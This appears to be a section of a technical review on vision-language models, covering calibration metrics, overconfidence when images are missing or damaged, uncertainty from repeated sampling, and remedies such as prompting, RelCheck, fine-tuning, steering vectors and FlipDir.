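### Expected calibration error

A tester has to ask a question several times before flips can show that the answer is unreliable. A confidence value could show this with the first answer if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The value can be a number the model writes when asked (stated confidence) or one calculated from the probabilities of its answer tokens (internal confidence).

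The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts answers into M groups by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Researchers often use ten groups, but three are enough for an example with 100 answers.

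| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 10 | 55% | 60% | 5 points | 0.005 |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0.045 |
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 0.090 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.14, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful, though. A model that is right 72% of the time and always states 72% confidence has an ECE of zero, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

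A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

### Confidence when the picture is missing

Visual training can damage calibration on ordinary text. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave the same text questions from MMLU and ARC to LLaVA-1.5-7B and its backbone, Vicuna. LLaVA got 39.8% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, while Vicuna got 53.9% right with an ECE of 0.20. If the calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, average confidence was about 82% for LLaVA and 74% for Vicuna, which would mean that visual training made the model more confident even though it became less accurate.

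These ECE values use the probability of the chosen option as confidence. With two other ways of calculating confidence, LLaVA's ECE was only 0.12 and 0.16, against 0.07 and 0.09 for Vicuna. LLaVA is less well calibrated than Vicuna on all three measures, but how much worse depends heavily on the measure. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, though the researchers saw similar overconfidence in a Qwen-based model.

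Kim and colleagues then replaced the pictures in 4,500 image questions with written descriptions. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and its ECE rose from 0.09 to 0.25. To test whether details missing from the descriptions explained this, they had an image generator make new pictures from the same descriptions. With the new pictures, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and ECE fell to 0.15. The new pictures couldn't restore the missing details except by chance, so much of the decline seems to have come from having no picture at all. LLaVA may have been trained to answer questions of this kind mainly with pictures.

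Newer models are overconfident even when they have the picture. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) asked Qwen3-VL models to state their confidence on 13 sets of image questions, most of them mathematical. The average ECE was 0.42 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.40 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.55, so their stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

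The averages cover a wide range of results. The smaller model had an expected calibration error of only 0.02 on everyday photographs, where it got 84% right, and 0.79 on competition mathematics, where it got 17% right. It seems to state high confidence regardless of the task, so it looks well calibrated when the questions are easy.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the diagrams from a set of mathematics problems that need them. The smaller model's average confidence fell from 93% to 70%, though many of the problems had become unanswerable. A user who relied on the stated confidence would get little warning that an image had failed to upload.

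### Where confident errors come from

Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 replies by hand and sorted the wrong answers given with more than 40% confidence by cause. In the largest group, the model misperceived the picture, either describing something that was not there or misreading something that was. The rest came from faulty reasoning or from relying on prior knowledge over the picture.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a confidence of 41% is low, the researchers selected the sample themselves, and the replies appear to come from a model they had already trained to give better confidence values. Misreading the picture also caused many of the errors in the physics study by Syal and colleagues. When mathematics problems were printed as images, however, models usually read them correctly and made their mistakes afterwards. Misreading is therefore a more likely cause of error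 with diagrams and photographs than with clearly printed text.

### What a model's probabilities reveal

A model's internal confidence can be more useful than the confidence it states. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) measured internal confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a model's answer. He showed two models with about 2 billion parameters 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names for the dish, and damaged the photographs in six ways and at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition.

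| Condition | Wrong answers, about 100 photographs | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The model made only one mistake on undamaged photographs, where the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for internal confidence. The 0.92 means only that this wrong answer had lower internal confidence than 92% of the right ones. The conditions in the table are better evidence, though most still include fewer than 15 errors.

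In severe darkness, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while internal confidence fell by less than 6 points and no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. In those conditions, checking the photograph's brightness would be a better safeguard than any confidence threshold.

The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of five trial attempts, even with the best of three prompts. Its internal confidence was worse at detecting errors, and many of its results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Ferdous notes that the prompt may have encouraged Qwen2-VL-2B's tendency to state about 90%. He tested only small models, so it is unclear whether the stated confidence of larger ones leaves out as much information about likely errors.

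### Using repeated answers as a measure of confidence

Many commercial models don't reveal their token probabilities, but a user can ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary. Entropy turns this variation into a number:

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

where p_a is the share of replies that give answer a. If ten replies all say the bicycle is red, H is 0. If seven say red and three say orange, H is 0.61. Semantic entropy first groups replies that mean the same thing, so "red" and "it's a red bike" count as one answer.

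*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten replies per question about photographs taken by blind people. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy separated poor photographs from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.81, and vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC was lower, at 0.75, when the photograph and the question were each clear but didn't fit together, for example because the question could refer to several objects.

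Answer length may explain some of this success. For Gemma 4 12B, length alone separated poor photographs from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model declined to answer on 71% of the poor photographs and 3% of the clear ones, and a refusal is usually longer than an answer such as "red".

Repeated sampling needs a chance level too, because two sets of ten replies to the same input will rarely have the same entropy. Wang and colleagues set one by splitting the replies to an unaltered input into two halves and counting how often one half varied more than the other. They then used three other scores based on repeated answers to check whether altered inputs increased variation more often than this chance level. Image alterations did in 117 of 168 settings, and text alterations did in 61 of 120. Most of these alterations made the input worse, for instance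 by adding blur or vague wording, so a good score should have risen. Harmless alterations stayed within two points of the chance level.

The uncertainty scores were poor at identifying which alterations would cause an error. On computer-drawn scenes, the increase in uncertainty distinguished alterations that turned a right answer into a wrong one from the rest with a median AUROC of only 0.60. This median covers all the scores tested, including some based on internal probabilities.

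## Choosing a remedy

Any user can edit the photograph or the prompt and check the reply, but training a model or altering its activations normally requires access to its weights. Users of commercial models lack that access, so they can fine-tune a model only if its developer offers this as a service.

### Changing the input

The surest way to stop irrelevant images from affecting an answer is to leave them out. In tests by Huynh and colleagues, removing them fully restored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, while naming the relevant image did not. A user who knows which image matters can delete the rest.

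Software that receives a whole folder of photographs has to choose the relevant one itself. It could ask the model which image the question is about, then send only that one. On What's Up, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right image out of six 85.4% of the time. It scores 97.1% when given only the right image, and would presumably score 25%, the chance rate for four options, when given a wrong one. This method should therefore give it about 0.854 × 97.1% + 0.146 × 25% = 87%, compared with the 74.1% it scored with all six images. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B picked the right image only 34.3% of the time. Assuming the same 25% on wrong images, it would reach only about 51% even if it answered perfectly whenever it had the right one.

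Cropping applies the same idea to a single photograph. Cutting the sale poster out of the street scene removes its visual tokens, which an instruction to ignore the poster cannot do. Huynh and colleagues removed whole images, not parts of one, so we can't infer from their result how much cropping would help. Cropping can also remove something needed to answer the question, such as the van when the question is where the van is. It also shifts the remaining objects relative to the encoder's fixed patches, which sometimes changes the answer.

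Software should also confirm that an image has arrived before it sends the question, since models often describe images that are missing.

### Changing the prompt

Bae and colleagues found that a reasoning model's answers were usually wrong when its written reasoning dwelt on distractors, so they wrote a prompt that tells the model to focus on the target object and reason from that object's features. For a question about the red bicycle, such a prompt might ask the model to find the bicycle, list its features and answer only from the list.

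The prompt made models more robust on Idis and Waterbirds, but Bae and colleagues present it as a check on their explanation, not as a full solution. It relies on the model to identify the target object, which is hard when an insect sits among a dog's toys. They also tried to control the length of the reasoning by prompt, but this had no useful effect.

In the three ordinary models that Hua and colleagues tested, step-by-step prompts and worked examples raised accuracy on both the text and picture forms of the question, but did not reliably narrow the gap between the two. They are still worth using when the only goal is more correct answers.

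Asking a model to transcribe the text in an image, such as a scanned document, before answering can help or hurt, depending on the model. Van Sprang and colleagues tested this on REST, counting only questions that the model could read perfectly. GPT-5-mini, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-4B improved on many of the question sets. DeepSeek-VL2-Small got worse on all four, losing 13.1 points on MMLU and 12.8 on school science questions, and GPT-4o-mini lost at least 5 points on MMLU.

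These mixed results make sense if misreading was rarely the problem, because transcription then adds little information and makes the reply longer. REST counts a reply in the wrong format as an error, so format errors may account for some of the losses. A user should test prompts with and without transcription on a few dozen documents before choosing. If the original text is available, pasting it in makes transcription unnecessary.

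### Checking stated relations afterwards

A user can also correct the model's reply without changing the model. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) compares the relations between objects stated in a reply with evidence from other programs. It extends Woodpecker, an earlier method that checks objects and their attributes but not how the objects relate.

The system first extracts the objects that the reply mentions. An object detector draws a box around each one it finds, and a vision-language model (GPT-5.4-mini) answers questions about colours and other attributes. RelCheck then adds two sources of evidence about relations. One is a network that lists triplets such as (cat, wearing, hat). The other is plain geometry. If x is the horizontal position of the centre of a box, from 0 at the left edge of the picture to 1 at the right, then

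$$A \text{ is left of } B \quad \text{if} \quad x_A < x_B - 0.08$$

Suppose the woman in the street photograph is centred at 0.40 and the bicycle at 0.55. Since 0.40 is below the cutoff of 0.47, the system records that she is left of the bicycle. If she were centred at 0.50, it would record nothing, because the two would be too closely aligned. GPT-5.4 receives all the evidence and rewrites any statement that conflicts with it. To avoid introducing new errors, the system discards a rewrite that changes fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters.

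Patil and colleagues tested this on LLaVA v1 13B with part of MME, an existing test. That part covers four topics (existence, number, position and colour), each with 30 images and two yes-or-no questions per image. The score for a topic is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200 per topic and 800 in total.

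| Result | LLaVA alone | Woodpecker-style check | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, questions right | 50.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Position, both questions right | 0% | 36.7% | 60.0% |
| Total score, out of 800 | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

Most of the improvement in the total comes from checking objects and attributes, which Woodpecker already did. The added benefit of checking relations is less certain. RelCheck and the Woodpecker-style check disagreed on 35 of the 240 questions, and RelCheck was right on 21 of them. McNemar's statistic for 21 against 14 is 1.4, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. In a better-controlled comparison, where GPT-5.4 made the corrections both times, adding the evidence about relations did produce a significant gain (p = 0.025).

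The checker also rejects some true statements, because the detector misses objects. On the hardest questions in POPE, the checker raised the share of absent objects that the system correctly denied from 26% to 83%, but lowered the share of present objects that it correctly confirmed from 98% to 80%. Flat boxes don't show whether one object is in front of another, or whether a woman is riding a bicycle or standing behind it, so for these relations the system depends on the network that lists triplets.

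RelCheck doesn't need access to the weights of the model it corrects, so it could check the replies of a commercial model. However, LLaVA v1 is an old model that did no better than guessing on position, and RelCheck calls two much stronger models. A user with access to GPT-5.4-mini could ask it the original question directly, but the study doesn't report how well that would work.

Having the model review its own reply takes fewer resources. Patil and colleagues argue that this check is likely to fail because the same visual weakness will affect the review.

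### Training a model to use or ignore the image

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their six small models on 1,136 WhatIfVis examples, each pairing an odd image with an instruction to consider or ignore it. They used LoRA, training small matrices added to the attention layers, which takes much less compute than updating every weight. Average paired accuracy rose from 14.7% to 52.7%.

All the training examples were of one kind, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The skill transferred well to questions about colour, where paired accuracy approached 80%, but less well to number, and hardly at all to weight. Li and colleagues suggest that training can teach a model to use what it detects in an image, but not to infer which object is heavier from the tilt of a balance.

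These questions all come from one benchmark and use the same pair of instructions, so the result doesn't show that the models would obey another instruction, such as "describe only the objects". The same kind of training with sentences in place of images raised paired accuracy from 43.4% to 86.3%, a slightly larger gain than with images. Fine-tuning therefore improved control over images but didn't close the gap with text.

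### Training with pictures in place of words

Hua and colleagues used their word-swapping method to make training data as well as a test. They took general text instructions, replaced some of the words with pictures and left the answers unchanged. This gave 116,722 examples, averaging 1.75 pictures each. They then added the examples to the usual visual training of Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Training of Qwen2-VL-7B | Modality gap on TokenSwap, points |
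|---|---|
| Usual visual training | 23.2 |
| With the extra examples as text only | 26.8 |
| With pictures replacing some words | 16.7 |

In the middle row, the same examples without pictures widened the gap, so the improvement came from the pictures rather than the extra data. A smaller experiment on InternVL3-8B reduced that model's gap from 30.3 to 23.0 points. Nearly all of the reduction came from higher accuracy on questions with pictures, which rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, while accuracy on text stayed about the same.

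The training and test questions came from different collections, but the same procedure produced the pictures in both. Hua and colleagues report that the benefit depends on this similarity and may not carry over from natural pictures to images of printed words. When they trained on images of printed words, accuracy at reading such words rose from 90.0% to 92.7%, and scores on standard image benchmarks did not noticeably fall.

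### Training with distractors

To make a model less sensitive to irrelevant images, Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the same answer with and without them. Each of the 12,708 training questions came in five versions, with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 distractors. Let p₀(a) be the probability that the model gives to option a when it sees only the relevant image, and p_N(a) the probability with N distractors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first:

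$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N) = \sum_a p_0(a) \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_N(a)}$$

Suppose the model gives "left" 80% and "right" 20% when it sees one photograph, and 50% each when it sees six. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. It would be zero if the distractors changed nothing. Training minimizes the ordinary error on the right answer plus the average divergence:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{N \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_N)$$

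The number λ sets the weight of the consistency penalty. Training treats p₀ as fixed within each step, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making its single-image answer worse.

With five distractors, circular accuracy rose about 16 points, from 51.4% to 67.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with λ set to zero, reached 64.1%, so about 13 of the 16 points came from training with distractors and 3 from the divergence. The divergence mattered more for counting questions. Averaged over different numbers of distractors, accuracy on them fell from 64.1% to 56.4% with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 65.8% with the divergence.

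These gains are good evidence of transfer because the training did not use the five benchmarks. Accuracy without distractors also rose, from 70.7% to 74.8%. Five distractors still lowered the trained model's accuracy by about 8 points, compared with 19 before training. Huynh and colleagues tested only extra images as distractors, so it is unclear whether the training would help with a distracting poster inside the relevant photograph.

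### Rewarding rules that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several replies, and training makes the better ones more likely. *MM-IFEval-Pro* applies this to instructions with rules that a program can check. The model generates four replies to each of 13,547 prompts, and each reply's reward is the share of rules it meets. If a prompt has three rules and the four replies meet three, two, two and one of them, training makes the first reply more likely and the last less likely.

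| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval-Pro | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| MM-IFEval, all questions | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| MM-IFEval, image-dependent questions | 51% | 52% |
| MIA-Bench | 84.9% | 86.5% |
| IFEval | 83.9% | 86.7% |

The gain is 10.6 points on the test that shares its rule types with the training data and 1.6 to 3.0 points on the other three tests. The 52% score on image-dependent questions is only one more right answer out of 100 than before training, and InternVL3.5-8B lost one after the same training. The method therefore seems to improve how well models write to a specification more than how well they follow instructions about a picture's content.

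It did help with tasks printed inside images, and the training set included examples of these. By the estimate used earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on them rose from 62–71% to 77–84%. Average scores on nine general benchmarks barely changed for either model. The training used 64 processors and made 15 passes through the data, which required the model to write more than 800,000 replies.

Developers can also include format instructions in the original visual training or try merging in weights from the backbone.

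### Correcting stated confidence

Calibration training rewards a model for confidence that matches its accuracy. One suitable penalty is the squared difference introduced earlier for forecasts, applied here to the stated confidence c. If the model is right with probability p, its average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

The average penalty is smallest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its probability of being right, p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.35 if it states 93%. Xiao and colleagues also trained models to state better confidence values.

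A user without access to the weights can correct the model's stated confidence afterwards. If a model states 93% confidence in every answer but gets 60% right on a trial set, the user can read 93% as 60%. This lowers the calibration error, at least for similar questions, but leaves AUROC unchanged. Asking the same question several times is a more promising way to find the answers that need checking.

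### Finding and setting a steering vector

A user with a model's weights can change its activations while it runs instead of retraining it. Li and colleagues did this to control whether a model follows the image or its prior knowledge. They first had to find where in the network the choice occurs, so they used activation patching, as Song and colleagues did for spatial relations.

The researchers copied the output of the attention layers at the last token between a "consider" run and an "ignore" run on the same image and question, to find the range of layers that switched the answer. The original models obeyed both instructions on too few items for this to work, so the researchers used the fine-tuned models instead. In all six, the choice depended on a band of at most 12 layers in the middle to upper part of the network.

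Next, they searched for a single direction that carries the choice. Let u be a vector of length one, h_t the activation in the run they want to change and h_s the activation in the other run. They replaced only the part of h_t that lies along u:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^{T})\,h_t + uu^{T}h_s$$

Here I is the identity matrix, so the first term is h_t without its component along u. They adjusted u until this replacement made the model give the other run's answer. The resulting u is the steering vector.

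To use it, they no longer need a second run. They set the part along u to a fixed number c, with one value for following the image and another for following prior knowledge:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^{T})\,h + c\,u$$

Setting the component of an activation h = (3, 1) along the direction u = (1, 0) to c = −2 gives (−2, 1), leaving the second number unchanged.

Li and colleagues applied this to the original models, with no instruction about the image in the prompt. Paired accuracy rose from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction at the same layers gave 5.9%, so the improvement depends on having the right direction. The next table shows how often the instruction changed the answer in all three versions, calculated as before.

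| Answer the model prefers for images | Instruction only | Fine-tuned | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested one, both times | 14.7% | 52.7% | 37.7% |
| The image's answer, both times | 31.0% | 9.8% | 17.0% |
| The prior-knowledge answer, both times | 54.2% | 35.7% | 39.9% |
| The opposite of the requested one, both times | 0.1% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

Steering left the answer unchanged on about 57% of items, compared with 85% for a typed instruction. But it replaces the instruction, so it doesn't make the model better at obeying what a user types, and somebody still has to decide when to apply it. Finding the vector also required fine-tuning a copy of each model.

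### Steering against answer flips

Jung and colleagues used a related method, FlipDir, to reduce answer flips. They collected pairs of an original image and a nearly identical copy that changed the model's answer, and recorded how the activations differed. From these differences they calculated the eight directions that best summarize the change, stored in a matrix U. While the model writes, the method weakens the part of the activation h that lies along them:

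$$h' = h - \alpha\,UU^{T}h$$

The strength α lies between 0 and 1. The method starts steering when the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens differ by less than 0.3, and stops when they differ by more than 0.7. Steering at every token instead disturbed more answers that had been stable.

Across nine sets of images and alterations, FlipDir restored 45% to 67% of flipped answers in Qwen3-VL-8B and 44% to 56% in Gemma-3-12B. But it also changed 6% to 20% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to the original images and 12% to 30% of Gemma-3-12B's.

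Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often answers flip. If steering restores a share F of flipped answers and preserves a share N of stable ones, it changes more answers than it restores whenever the flip rate is below

$$f = \frac{1-N}{F + 1 - N}$$

For physics questions with altered brightness, Qwen3-VL-8B had F = 64.5% and N = 87.9%, which gives a threshold of about 16%. If darkening flips the answers for 100 of 1,000 photographs, steering would restore about 64 of those answers but change about 109 of the 900 stable ones, leaving about 145 altered answers instead of 100. Steering may change fewer stable answers in ordinary use if the test images came from unusually borderline questions. Even so, FlipDir is better suited to tasks where answers flip often.

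"Restored" also means returned to the model's original answer, right or wrong. The method adds about 8% to the computation needed to write a reply. It needs a new calibration for each model, type of question and kind of alteration, and it requires knowing in advance which program makes the alterations.

### Contrastive decoding and attention to actions

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is an earlier approach to errors that come from prior knowledge. The model predicts each word twice, once with the real image v and once with a distorted copy v′, and the method favours words that depend on the real image:

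$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid v, x) - \alpha \log p(y \mid v', x)$$

Suppose the model gives "riding" 50% and "beside" 40% with the street photograph, but 70% and 10% with a badly blurred copy. With α = 1, the scores correspond to 0.5²/0.7 = 0.36 for "riding" and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "beside", so the correct word, "beside", scores higher. Running the model on the blurred copy as well roughly doubles the computation.

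VCD gave small gains on questions about whether objects are present, but it is unreliable on questions about relations. In *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement*, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on photographs of actions in MMRel from 71.1% to 64.7% but raised InstructBLIP-7B's from 65.5% to 69.0%.

The same paper proposes to increase attention to the parts of an image that show an action. The researchers changed the verb in a question, for example from "hold" to "ride", and looked for attention heads that shifted most to other parts of the image. The five most sensitive heads in a layer select the parts to strengthen, and parts that the five least sensitive heads also favour drop out as background. The method then raises the match score S of each selected visual token in every head of that layer:

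$$\tilde{S} = S + \beta\,|S|$$

The researchers set β to 1, which changes a score of 2 to 4 and a score of −2 to 0. The reply takes almost no extra time to produce.

This method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the MMRel photographs to 78.1%. All five models tested improved, but they are old and have 7 to 13 billion parameters. On image-level questions about actions in R-Bench, the gains were only 0.5 to 1.4 points. For LLaVA-1.5-7B's open answers about the MMRel photographs, a judge model's average grade barely rose, from 7.84 to 7.91 out of 10. The evidence for the method is therefore stronger for yes-or-no questions than for descriptions.

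### Matching remedies to failures

The gains in the next table are not comparable because they come from different tests and models. The transfer column shows how far each result holds beyond the data used to build the remedy. "Weights" includes methods that need only a model's activations or full token probabilities.

| Failure | Remedy | Measured effect | Transfer | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
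| Ignores "consider" or "ignore" | Fine-tuning on WhatIfVis | Paired accuracy 14.7% to 52.7% | To new kinds of question in the same benchmark, weakest for number and weight | Yes |
| Ignores "consider" or "ignore" | Steering vector | Paired accuracy 14.7% to 37.7% | Same benchmark | Yes |
| Does worse with pictures than words | TokenSwap training | Gap 23.2 to 16.7 points | New questions, same way of making pictures | Yes |
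| Does worse with printed images than text | Transcribing first | Helps some models; DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13.1 points on MMLU | No training involved | No |
| Distracted by other images | Removing them | Full recovery if the right image remains | No training involved | No |
| Distracted by other images | Answer-consistency training | Circular accuracy 51.4% to 67.0% | To five separate benchmarks | Yes |
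| Distracted by objects in the image | Prompt to focus on the target | More robust on Idis | Also helped on Waterbirds | No |
| Invents relations | RelCheck | Accuracy on position 50% to 75% | Existing test, one old model | No |
| Invents relations | More attention to actions | MMRel actions 71.1% to 78.1% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Existing tests, five old models | Yes |
| Invents relations | Contrastive decoding | MMRel actions 71.1% to 64.7% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | Helped some other models | Yes |
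| Breaks format rules | Reinforcement learning | 78.7% to 89.3% on its own test | 1.6 to 3.0 points on other tests | Yes |
| Misses image-dependent instructions, including scope | Reinforcement learning | 51% to 52% on MM-IFEval | Little or none | Yes |
| Flips its answer | FlipDir | Restores 44% to 67% of flipped answers, changes 6% to 30% of answers to original images | New images, same kinds of alteration | Yes |
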